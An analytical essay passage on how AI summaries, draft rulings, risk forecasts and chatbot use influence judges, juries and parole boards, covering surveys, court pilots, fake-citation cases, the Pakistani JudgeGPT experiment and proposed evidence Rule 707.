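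Procedure probably explains part of this contrast, but judges also differ from police officers and job-centre clerks. They have more status and independence, their training encourages them to trust their own judgement, and a lawyer is often there to tell them why the score is wrong. A cleaner test would keep the officials and the tool the same, and require written reasons for overrides in a random half of cases.

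People may not override a recommendation even when doing so is easy. Kentucky's judges could reject one with a few words on the phone, but they became more lenient once the recommendations appeared.

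## What changes when AI summarises the case or drafts the ruling?

A judge who distrusts an AI summary has to read the hundreds of pages it was meant to replace, whereas she could ignore a risk score and still decide from the file. She can disagree with the summary, but she can weigh only the facts she knows about, and the summary largely determines what those are.

Some judges make good use of details that a summary might omit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. Those judges seemed better at picking out what mattered in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances. The sample is small, but if the skill is real, a summary that drops such details removes a good judge's main advantage over the software.

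A draft ruling supplies the reasons as well as the result. A judge who receives a score of 4 out of 6 still has to work out what to order and why, whereas one who receives a draft can just sign it. She has to write something else if she rejects it, which may take hours, so the draft becomes a default, as in the Chinese courts.

The reasons in a ruling also matter after the case ends, because a higher court may review them and other judges may follow them. By changing the reasons, AI can therefore affect what later courts decide without changing who won the original case, and the agreement rate would not show this.

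### One motion, from filing to order

In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026), who writes for trial lawyers, points out that AI can now read both sides' papers on a motion (a request for a court order), analyse the legal issues and draft a tentative ruling, which the judge may still change.

In an invented case, a company dismisses a 58-year-old saleswoman, and she sues for age discrimination. The company moves for summary judgment, asking to win without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. It files 600 pages of evidence. Somewhere in them, a manager testifies that he wanted "fresh energy" on the sales team. The table shows how the motion moves through a court that uses AI at every stage.

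| Stage | What the AI does | What could survive unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence | Searches for statements that show age bias | It misses "fresh energy", which doesn't mention age |
| Timeline | Lists the main events in order | It leaves out a glowing performance review from the month before the dismissal |
| Legal research | Finds earlier cases about similar remarks | It returns cases that employers won and misses one that an employee won |
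| Preparing for the hearing | Suggests questions for the lawyers | Most of them probe the saleswoman's case, so the company's story gets little scrutiny |
| Tentative ruling | Drafts a decision for the company | The judge polishes the wording but keeps the structure and the result |
| Final order | Adds findings and citations | It includes a finding the judge never made, or a case that does not exist |

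Only the last row involves an outright falsehood. A timeline that omits a performance review may be accurate in every line, so a judge who checks its dates will find nothing wrong. If the software then drafts the ruling from its own summary, the omissions carry over, and a judge who compares the two documents will find that they agree.

Experts quoted in TechYes' *AI judges arbitration* consider organising a timeline a lower-risk use of AI in court and legal analysis a higher-risk one. That ranking makes sense if the AI gets a date wrong, since dates are easy to check, but it is less convincing if the AI leaves out an event, because someone has to know about the event to notice that it is missing.

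The saleswoman's lawyer is the best safeguard. If her brief quotes the "fresh energy" remark and the judge reads the brief, the AI's omission does no harm. Roughly:

chance that an error survives = chance that the AI makes it × chance that the judge misses it × chance that the lawyers fail to correct it

With made-up values of 10%, 50% and 20%, one such error in a hundred would survive. But if the lawyers never learn that the judge is relying on an AI summary, they can't correct it, so the last figure could rise to 100% and five in a hundred would survive. The true number is probably higher still, because a hurried judge is likely to miss the same subtle remarks that the software misses. Showing the lawyers a tentative ruling before the hearing helps because they can attack its reasoning, but they still can't see the summary behind it.

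### How many judges use AI?

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from a survey of American federal judges by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. The table shows what the judges said they used AI for.

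| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Only two judges said they drafted orders or other case documents with AI. But legal research and document review can also influence a ruling, because they determine which precedents and passages of evidence the judge reads.

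Some answers probably understate AI use. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, though they had earlier reported using one of the listed tools. Judges said that other people in their chambers used AI for research more often than they did themselves (39.8%), and some did not know what their staff used. One said they used no AI but that their spouse did and passed on the findings. About a fifth of judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers and 24.1% had no official policy, so a judge may well read a clerk's memo without knowing that AI helped write it.

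With 112 replies, the true share of weekly or daily users could be anywhere from about 15% to 30% through chance alone. The sample may also be skewed, because enthusiasts may have been keener to answer or heavy users may have preferred to keep quiet. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) emphasises the 60% in its headline, but Jaitley and colleagues' description, "broad but infrequent", is better. Use may have grown since December 2025.

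Much less is known about state courts, which hear most American cases. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that only 10–12% of the 135 judges surveyed in San Diego County responded. According to a judge there, most judges were unwilling to discuss their use of AI, and several had stopped using the tools after getting inaccurate answers.

### Learned Hand, an AI clerk for judges

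In February 2026, Los Angeles County's court, one of the largest in the United States, began testing a tool built for judges by the start-up Learned Hand. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the contract is worth about $314,000. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said that six civil judges and their research attorneys mainly used the tool for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings. Riverside County's court has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven attorneys access to the tool. They mostly use it to draft research memos for judges, and the court says it doesn't use the tool for tentative rulings.

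Learned Hand says the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use its product, Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. It is unclear from the company's statement whether the Michigan justices use it to find precedents, draft opinions or do something else.

It is unclear whether the Los Angeles tool has been used on a live case. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that judges were testing it on motions they had already decided, and that the court was months or years away from using such a tool. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether plaintiffs know about the testing. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

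Testing the tool on old motions is a sensible way to look for errors and see how often its answer matches the judge's. It can't measure the tool's influence on the judge, who ruled before the tool produced anything. The court says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. A tool could meet those standards and still pull judges towards its answer in close cases.

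The comparison with law clerks is also the best argument in the tool's favour. Judges have long read memos and signed drafts that someone else wrote, and a clerk can leave out an important fact as easily as software can. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, adds that a court can test a machine for bias more easily than it can test a person. He has a point, although the company has not yet published its test results. But a judge learns a clerk's weaknesses over months of working together, and different clerks make different mistakes. If many courts buy the same tool, they may all overlook the same kind of fact.

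The software can also imitate the judge's writing. Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* quotes press coverage saying that the tool uses samples of a judge's writing style "to help reach conclusions and even draft tentative rulings". A draft in the judge's own style needs less editing, but it may also be harder to read critically because it sounds like something the judge has already thought. The court's spokesman replied that such assistance does not replace the judge's independent role in deciding the case.

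The contract could extend the tool beyond civil cases, to motions to suppress evidence in criminal cases and requests for relief from people who have already been convicted. Two senior judges told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who was there feared that courts would take the AI's tentative decision as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis". This fear of anchoring is reasonable given the experiments on judges. Slayton and Klapper denied any plan to use the tool this way, although the court confirmed that the contract permits it.

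### Deciding before or after reading the AI's answer

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey of federal judges, told Wu how he uses AI. Before a hearing, he uploads the court filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline of the case and of each side's claims. He may also ask it for questions to put to the lawyers, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He sometimes has it draft the ruling, but only after he has decided, and only in areas of law he knows well. Two state judges, Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida, also said they decide first and use AI for a starting draft.

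Making the decision before reading the AI's draft should weaken anchoring, because a judge who reads the draft first may find it persuasive and never work out what she would have thought without it. Deciding first also makes errors easier to spot, since a judge who has decided that the saleswoman should get her trial will notice at once if the draft contains the opposite ruling.

Tom Martin calls this the "First Draft Trap" in *The AI Law Professor* (2026), a column on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. He argues that an AI draft is unusually tempting to anchor on because it looks like something a lawyer would write, and that lawyers used to do their most important thinking in front of a blank page.

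If Martin is right, having AI draft the ruling after the judge has decided also has a drawback. Writing out the reasons for a decision tests it, because a judge who can't make the argument work may realise that she has reached the wrong result. A language model can write a fluent opinion for either side, so the judge no longer struggles to write up a weak decision. A judge who wants that check could recover some of it by asking the AI for the best opinion against her ruling.

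Rodriguez's method also leaves his decision open to the AI's influence. He drafts after deciding, but he reads the AI's timeline before the hearing, so it can affect which facts he considers when he decides. He says he does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes". If he reads the main filings anyway, an omission from the timeline matters little, but a judge with a hundred cases that morning may have only the timeline to go on.

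Arbitration, in which the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further. The American Arbitration Association, which runs such proceedings, has an AI arbitrator that drafts the award for a human arbitrator to review. The human can reject the draft, but may look for mistakes in it rather than ask who should win. The review is especially important because American courts seldom overturn an arbitration award for getting the law or the facts wrong. Unlike criminal defendants, though, the parties have agreed to arbitrate.

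### When nobody checks the draft

In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had to withdraw and correct rulings. Between them, the rulings cited cases that do not exist, misdescribed what a plaintiff had alleged and attributed invented quotations to plaintiffs. According to Wu, the judges traced the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Neals later banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers. Deciding before opening an AI tool would not have protected either judge, since by their account their staff had used one.

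Lawyers in the two cases alerted the judges, which they could do because they knew what their own clients had alleged and could look up the citations. If a ruling reduces a strong argument to one weak sentence, nobody can catch it in the same way, because the losing lawyer will think the judge was unpersuaded. The number of fake citations discovered is therefore a poor guide to how often AI has influenced a ruling.

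A California dispute over a dog shows how an error can get past several people who could have caught it. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the March 2026 appeal decision, *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos & Munoz*. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, the dog he had with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A friend sent Munoz a blogger's Reddit article about pet custody battles, which cited an invented precedent, *Marriage of Twigg*. Munoz's side cited *Twigg* and a second fake case, which apparently came from an AI tool. The court commissioner who heard the dispute ruled for Munoz and asked Torres Campos's lawyer to write the order. The lawyer included both fake cases, and the commissioner signed it.

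On appeal, Munoz's lawyer defended *Twigg* as a real precedent. She later said she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations, because they were in the lower court's official record. Mixon (2026), in *Citation Laundering*, describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents, each of which makes the next reader less likely to check.

The appeal court held that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies in material part on fictional cases, but it let the order stand because Torres Campos's own lawyer had drafted it and never objected. It also fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000. In May 2026 another California panel reversed a judgment in favour of a man accused of abusing his son. *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the trial judge had included bogus citations in her ruling despite being warned about them.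 A losing party who checks the citations and objects in time is in a much stronger position.

In *Campos*, the court found that the commissioner had made an error, but it did not discipline her or threaten other judges with discipline. A San Diego judge whom Saxena quotes described the ruling differently, saying that it reprimanded the commissioner and made signing unchecked AI work grounds for discipline. Under California's standards, judges should verify AI material that they or their staff produce, but the standards appear not to cover drafts from the parties' lawyers. The court identified this gap and thought that checking the citations in those drafts was equally important.

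Deciding a case before the order is drafted does not guarantee that the order's reasons are sound. The commissioner in *Campos* announced her decision before anyone drafted the order, much as Rodriguez does. There is no transcript of the hearing, so nobody can tell whether the fake cases affected her ruling or only appeared in the written order. The appeal court said that she might have reached the same result with real law, but that the fake cases may have changed how much weight she gave to the couple's wellbeing.

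### What happened when Pakistan gave judges an AI assistant

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in Pakistan. The researchers built an assistant, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and connected it to a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search picks the ten best-matching passages and leaves out the rest of the library. The system then passes those passages to the model, which writes an answer with footnotes.

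The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 got JudgeGPT and six 90-minute classes on how to use it, including how to check its sources. A group of 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the tool but took only the general course.

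To see whether the courts' output changed, the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had received both the tool and the specific training. In a district where about 20% of judges had received both, courts resolved about 1,850 more cases a year than in a district where none had, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell very slightly. These estimates rest on only one year of data after the rollout.

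The judges' writing did not seem to get worse. The researchers had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment began. The model chose the later opinion as the better one in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample of the pairs agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. However, the judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of their courses, so they may have picked their better work. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) also notes that the researchers did not report how often the tool made things up.

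These results are encouraging for overloaded courts, but they do not show whether AI changed who won. Mehmood and colleagues found little change in gender or religious bias in the language of the opinions, but that does not measure outcomes. The appeal rate is only a rough substitute for comparing outcomes. Appeals might have risen if JudgeGPT had led judges to the wrong result in some cases, but if it also made rulings more polished, losing parties might have been more easily persuaded that an appeal was hopeless. A better measure would be whether higher courts overturned more of the decisions, but that will take years to emerge.

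About 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said in a survey afterwards that they frequently used generative AI. The experiment therefore compares judges who had a purpose-built tool with judges who often used other AI tools, and it may understate the effect of working with AI rather than without it.

Specific training led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text, and less for writing whole passages or answering open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues think these narrower uses are more likely to leave the judge in charge. That is probably right for improving text, since the judge has already written it, but more doubtful for summaries, because the judge may never see what the tool left out. The model's tendencies could affect what it omits. In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), GPT-4o decided a case alone and was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy,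 the opposite of professional judges who had faced the same case. A model with that tendency might also leave sympathetic details out of a summary, though Posner and Saran did not test this.

Researchers could find out more quickly whether drafts change results by using a mock case. They could give every judge the same file, randomly assign half of them an AI draft that grants the motion and the other half one that denies it, and compare how often each group grants it. If some judges in each group had to write down a provisional ruling before opening the draft, the experiment would also show how much deciding first protects them from the draft's influence.

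## How do AI assessments reach a jury?

A lawyer may offer an AI system's output as evidence, such as a facial recognition match. An expert witness may have used AI to form an opinion or write it up. A juror may also ask a chatbot about the case at home, although judges tell jurors not to do their own research. The lawyers can challenge the match and question the expert in open court, but they may never learn that a juror used a chatbot. Jurors rarely see the risk scores that judges receive, because those scores estimate what a defendant might do next and a trial is about what he has done.

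### Machine output without an expert

American federal courts test an expert's opinion before the jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the opinion must show that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. The judge has to find each of these more likely than not.

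Rule 702 was written for human witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, says that Rule 702 covers AI when a testifying expert relies on it, but does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. For example, a facial recognition match could reach the jury through someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The rule against hearsay probably won't keep the match out either, because that rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software.

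According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering such output today usually only has to show that it is relevant and authentic. One way to authenticate it, under Rule 901(b)(9), is with evidence that the system produces an accurate result. This resembles a reliability test, except that the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could accept the evidence. If a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a matching system is reliable, she must exclude the match under Rule 702 because the chance is below 50%, but she may well have to admit it under Rule 901 because a reasonable juror could disagree with her.

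An expert can also stop jurors from misreading a number. For example, software might compare a robber's image with a million driving licence photos and wrongly report a match for one innocent person in 100,000. It would flag about ten innocent people, plus the robber if his photo is there. If nothing else connects a flagged man to the crime, the chance that he is the robber is at best about one in eleven. A juror who hears only that the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000 could easily think the man is almost certainly guilty.

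### The course of Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 was meant to extend Rule 702's requirements to machine output offered without an expert. It was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and Mondaq reports that it drew more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule for the time being and rewrote it for further study.

| | Draft published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
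|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" | A "product of artificial intelligence" |
| Reliability test | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out much the same test in full |
| Is an expert needed? | No | Ordinarily yes, with room for other proof in exceptional cases |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |

The argument continued after the redraft. On October 15 the committee heard from experts in Boston, who struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

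### Was the rule a good idea?

Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the draft rule addressed an existing problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft. According to the National Law Review, the department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The department prosecutes federal crimes, so it would often have to find an expert under the new rule.

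Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, points out that the term, taken literally, includes a computer printout. AAJ (2026), from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, doubts that courts would apply the rule consistently. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers, but AAJ notes that a Google Maps result is very different from a thermometer reading. Without an exemption, location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit every day, could face a full reliability hearing.

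The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with a definition of AI that is also broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which would include a navigation app that predicts arrival times. Both drafts also limit the rule to statements that would count as expert testimony if a human made them, and this is the better safeguard against covering too much. Judges would still have to decide which statements meet that condition.

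WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule would let in more bad evidence. Other critics worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers not to use one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". She seems to be right about the original draft, which would have added a test where there often is none. The redraft goes further and would normally require an expert.

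Cost is a more serious objection, because a poor defendant who wanted to use AI output would also have to pay for an expert. But the present system also hurts him if the prosecution can present a match through a technician and he can't afford anyone to explain what is wrong with it. Secrecy is another obstacle, because vendors of forensic tools are often reluctant to reveal their methods. A court that insisted on error rates and validation studies might lose some good tools along with the bad ones.

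One submission to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 complained that Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts, which each reader would have to translate for machines. For example, a human expert picks a method and then applies it to the facts, and lawyers can question each step. A neural network may have no separate step for applying a method. Testing the system on many cases with known answers might be better evidence of reliability than any explanation of how it works, but the redraft allows for this only in exceptional circumstances.

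The case for having some rule looks stronger than the case for this wording. Nobody seems to know how often AI output reaches federal juries without an expert witness, but it is hard to defend giving an opinion less scrutiny because no human will vouch for it. Even a perfect rule would control only what the jury hears, and jurors would still decide how much to believe it.

### When an expert witness uses AI

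If an expert testifies, Rule 702 clearly applies, and the other side can ask how she used AI. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the plaintiffs alleged that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* quotes one of his prompts: "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

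When an expert uses AI to prepare a report, the prompts may show that the expert asked for a conclusion favoring the paying side. Experts seldom left such a written request before, so the prompts could be more useful to a jury than the report. Baker Botts notes that only a handful of courts have addressed whether an expert's prompts can enter the record. Ontario may settle the question with a rule proposed by its civil rules committee, which would make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

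Courts have been more accepting of AI use when the expert formed an opinion before consulting the AI. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes a product liability case in which an expert finished his report on how to secure an axe head to its handle, then asked ChatGPT for the best method, and its answer matched his opinion. The court admitted his testimony because it saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his judgement.

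That is sensible for the expert's own judgement, but jurors who learn that ChatGPT agreed may count it as a second opinion. Its agreement could be very weak evidence that the expert is right, because the chatbot may have learned from the same engineering texts as the expert, and the wording of a question can steer its answer.

### Do jurors trust AI more than a human expert?

Jawwaad Johnson of the National Center for State Courts thinks people often treat AI output as factual, which inflates its credibility. Runyon (2025) reports his view in *AI evidence in jury trials*, but it is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental finding about jurors.

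The little experimental evidence there is suggests the opposite when a human expert uses the AI. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student project presented at the University of Lynchburg in April 2026, participants read one of four versions of a mock trial of a psychopathic defendant. The versions differed in the expert's gender and in whether the evidence included brain imaging or only verbal descriptions. Participants judged the defendant's guilt, recommended a sentence and rated the expert's credibility. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI.

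This is weak evidence. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the fall. The four versions appear to cover every combination of gender and evidence type, so the researchers probably told every participant about the AI. If so, the study can't show whether AI use changed verdicts, because it had no comparison group that never heard about the AI. Telling participants partway through may also have hinted that they were supposed to object.

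Johnson could still be right about AI output presented on its own. Jurors might accept a facial recognition match as a kind of measurement but trust an expert less if she seems to have let a chatbot do her job. Kennedy and colleagues' finding on facial recognition offers some support for this, but it concerned professionals deciding on warrants, not jurors.

Research on jurors is scarce. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), who study citizen jurors in Japan, write that earlier work suggests people do not widely prefer AI for ethical decisions, but that little of it has compared how much jurors rely on AI and on human judges. A good test of how juries weigh expert evidence would give mock juries the same facts and the same opinion, attributed at random to an AI system, a human expert or a human expert who used AI. The juries should also deliberate, since a juror who distrusts the AI may persuade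 the others to discount it.

### Jurors who ask a chatbot

In June 2026 a judge in Dallas, Georgia, stopped jury selection in a murder trial after learning that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others in the group. The judge held the person in contempt, released the rest of the group and rescheduled the trial for November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). The court found out only because the answer had spread.

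A juror who consults a chatbot is much harder to catch if she doesn't tell the other jurors and presents its argument as her own. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) found no report of a civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI, but reasonably suggests that some cases have gone undetected. The article describes chatbots as more dangerous than ordinary web searches. A juror who asks one to define negligence may get a confident answer that sounds like a judge's instruction but relies on the wrong state's law or has no legal basis.

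Even when a court discovers the misconduct, it can't simply ask jurors whether the answer changed their votes. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and Rule 606(b) generally bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations or what influenced their votes. The rule protects frank discussion and stops the losing side from harassing jurors until one regrets the verdict. Under a narrow exception for outside information, a juror may testify that the information reached the jury, but not what effect it had.

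In *Collier v. Roussis*, the Tennessee Supreme Court recently explained how a court can proceed without that testimony. *When jurors do their own research* (Eckler, 2026) summarises the case. Doctors had not given epinephrine to a pregnant patient with a severe allergic reaction. During deliberations, one juror went home, read the warning label on an EpiPen and told the others about it. The jury found for the defence.

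The court held that the side attacking a verdict must first show that material outside information probably reached the jury. Judges then presume prejudice, and the other side must show there is no reasonable possibility that the information would have changed a reasonable jury's verdict. Judges look at what the information was, whether it concerned a disputed issue, how many jurors received it and when, how much they discussed it, and how strong the rest of the evidence was.

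The court asks only what a reasonable jury might have done, so this test does not measure the label's influence on the actual jurors. The court could order a new trial even though the jurors ignored the label, or uphold a verdict that depended on it.

Chatbots make some of these factors harder to assess. A judge can read the same EpiPen label that a juror read, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and its answer can depend on how the juror described the case. A saved conversation would give the judge an exact record, but a juror who fears being held in contempt has a strong reason to delete it.

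A juror who types the testimony she heard into a chatbot and asks who should win may learn no new facts, but she receives an advisory AI judgement on the whole case, with reasons she can repeat to the other jurors. Rule 606(b) also has an exception for an improper "outside influence", which would probably cover this, although a lawyer could argue that the chatbot only helped her think about the evidence. If the jury acquits in a criminal case, the argument hardly matters because the acquittal is final.

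Preventing jurors from using AI is therefore more promising than investigating it afterwards. National Law Review recommends that lawyers ask prospective jurors about their use of AI, and that judges name generative AI in their instructions instead of forbidding only "internet research". Both steps take little effort, and some jurors may not think of using a chatbot as research.

### Could an assessment replace the jury's judgement?

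A demonstration at the University of North Carolina in October 2025 replaced human jurors with three chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok received a live mock trial as text, exchanged arguments and unanimously acquitted a Black teenager of robbery. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that a human judge had convicted the defendant in the real case behind the exercise. A single run of a mock trial can't show who was right, or whether chatbots judge better than people. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the demonstration, does not think AI should serve on criminal juries.

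In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti argues that even an accurate AI assessment could not do a jury's job, because judging guilt is a moral act. Jurors know they may be punishing an innocent person. They have to consider what kind of doubt they feel, and whether it calls for more discussion or means the evidence is too weak. If they convict, they accept responsibility for the punishment.

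Her argument is partly about what AI can't do, such as weighing outcomes in the light of shared ideals. People will dispute that, and it may become less convincing as the systems improve. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on those limits. Even if a perfectly accurate system put the chance of guilt at 95%, someone would still have to decide whether 95% is enough to send a person to prison. Juries can also acquit against the evidence because they think a case should never have come to court, and they can't work out when to do that from a probability of guilt.

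Juries already rely on experts. Few jurors could check a DNA analysis, but they accept it and still regard the verdict as their own. A reliable AI analysis of the same sample seems no different. The law also limits what experts may decide for the jury. In federal criminal trials, Rule 704(b) bars expert witnesses from saying whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. On the same principle, a court could admit an AI system's opinion about whose face is on a recording and exclude its opinion about guilt.

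This reply works well for AI evidence that lawyers can challenge in front of the jury, but not for a juror's private chatbot, which nobody can question. It also assumes that jurors will feel just as responsible after seeing the assessment, and they may not. Chakravarti cites the legal historian James Whitman's suggestion that unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people share the burden of a guilty verdict. A high guilt score might give a hesitant juror similar comfort, although the software can't share the responsibility. She might then vote to convict without having resolved her doubts.

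## How does AI advice work on boards?

Parole boards and company boards decide by vote, so AI advice can settle a case by persuading a single member. Suppose a five-member parole board is split two to two over whether to release a man who has served 12 years for robbery. The fifth member is undecided until she sees that the board's software rates him low risk. She votes for release, which gives him the majority he needs.

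If one member of a five-member board always follows the software's advice, the software decides every case in which the other four tie. How often they tie depends on how divided the board is. If each of the four is equally likely to vote either way, and they vote independently, they tie in 37.5% of cases (6 of the 16 possible combinations). If each votes for release 90% of the time, they tie in only about 5% of cases.

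The effect of AI advice also depends on the board's voting rule. Suppose all three members of a panel would release a prisoner, the software advises against it, and each member independently has a 10% chance of changing her vote as a result. If release requires a majority, the advice prevents it about 3% of the time. If release requires a unanimous vote, the advice prevents it 27% of the time, because only one member has to change her vote.

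Members may also defer to the AI to avoid a quarrel. They have to work together for years, and by going with the AI's score they can end an argument without anyone conceding to a rival. But boards are useful partly because their members make different mistakes. If five members are each right 70% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. An AI that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than any one member, but if they all follow it, the board will also be right only 75% of the time. The real loss of accuracy would be smaller, since members who read the same file share some of their errors. Members could avoid much of this loss by writing down a provisional vote before they see the AI's answer.

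Whoever commissions the analysis also influences what the board discusses. A chief executive who wants to buy a competitor might ask an AI which of three prices to offer. The directors would then spend the meeting on the price, and one of them would have to interrupt to ask whether the company should buy the competitor at all.

### Pennsylvania's parole board

Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2012. These were separate from the sentencing tool that the state's judges ignored. The project grew out of a review that the governor ordered after two parolees shot and killed two police officers. Berk, whose project produced the forecasts, evaluated them in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016).

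Each forecast put a prisoner in one of three groups: no arrest after release, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or an arrest for a violent one. It also carried a reliability rating of low, medium or high. The rating measured how consistently the algorithm gave the same answer for that prisoner, so even a "high reliability" forecast could be wrong.

From July to December 2012, some forecasts weren't ready in time for the hearing. The software still produced them, so Berk could compare prisoners whose forecasts the board saw with similar prisoners whose forecasts it didn't see. The two groups matched well, except that 54% of the first group were in prison for a violent offence, against 34% of the second, because staff had given violent cases priority. Berk therefore analysed violent and nonviolent offenders separately.

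Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62% without the forecasts and 58% with them. Berk thinks this difference is probably too small to matter. The group with forecasts included more violent offenders, which could account for about half of the difference, since the board released them less often anyway. The table shows release rates for prisoners whose forecasts were highly reliable.

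| Forecast | Nonviolent offenders, forecast hidden | Nonviolent offenders, forecast shown | Violent offenders, forecast hidden | Violent offenders, forecast shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Even without the forecasts, the board released more of the people whom the software rated as likely to stay out of trouble, because both relied on much the same information. Berk concludes that the overall pattern of releases did not change. But among people imprisoned for nonviolent offences who the software predicted would commit violence, the release rate fell from 54% to 39%. A forecast of violence would have surprised the board most in these cases, so one would expect a drop there if members treated the forecasts as evidence. Berk does not test this drop separately, and it may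 partly reflect chance.

Berk argues that the forecasts changed which prisoners the board released. He trained a statistical model on decisions that the board made with forecasts, then used it to project how the board would have decided 5,153 cases without them. In this projection, the board would have refused 17% of the people it released and released 48% of those it refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally, but even his cautious reading seems to credit the forecasts with too much influence. The projected decisions differed from the actual ones in about 29% of cases, and his models of the board's decisions were wrong about 30% of the time anyway. A model that inaccurate would produce roughly as many differences even if the forecasts had no influence.

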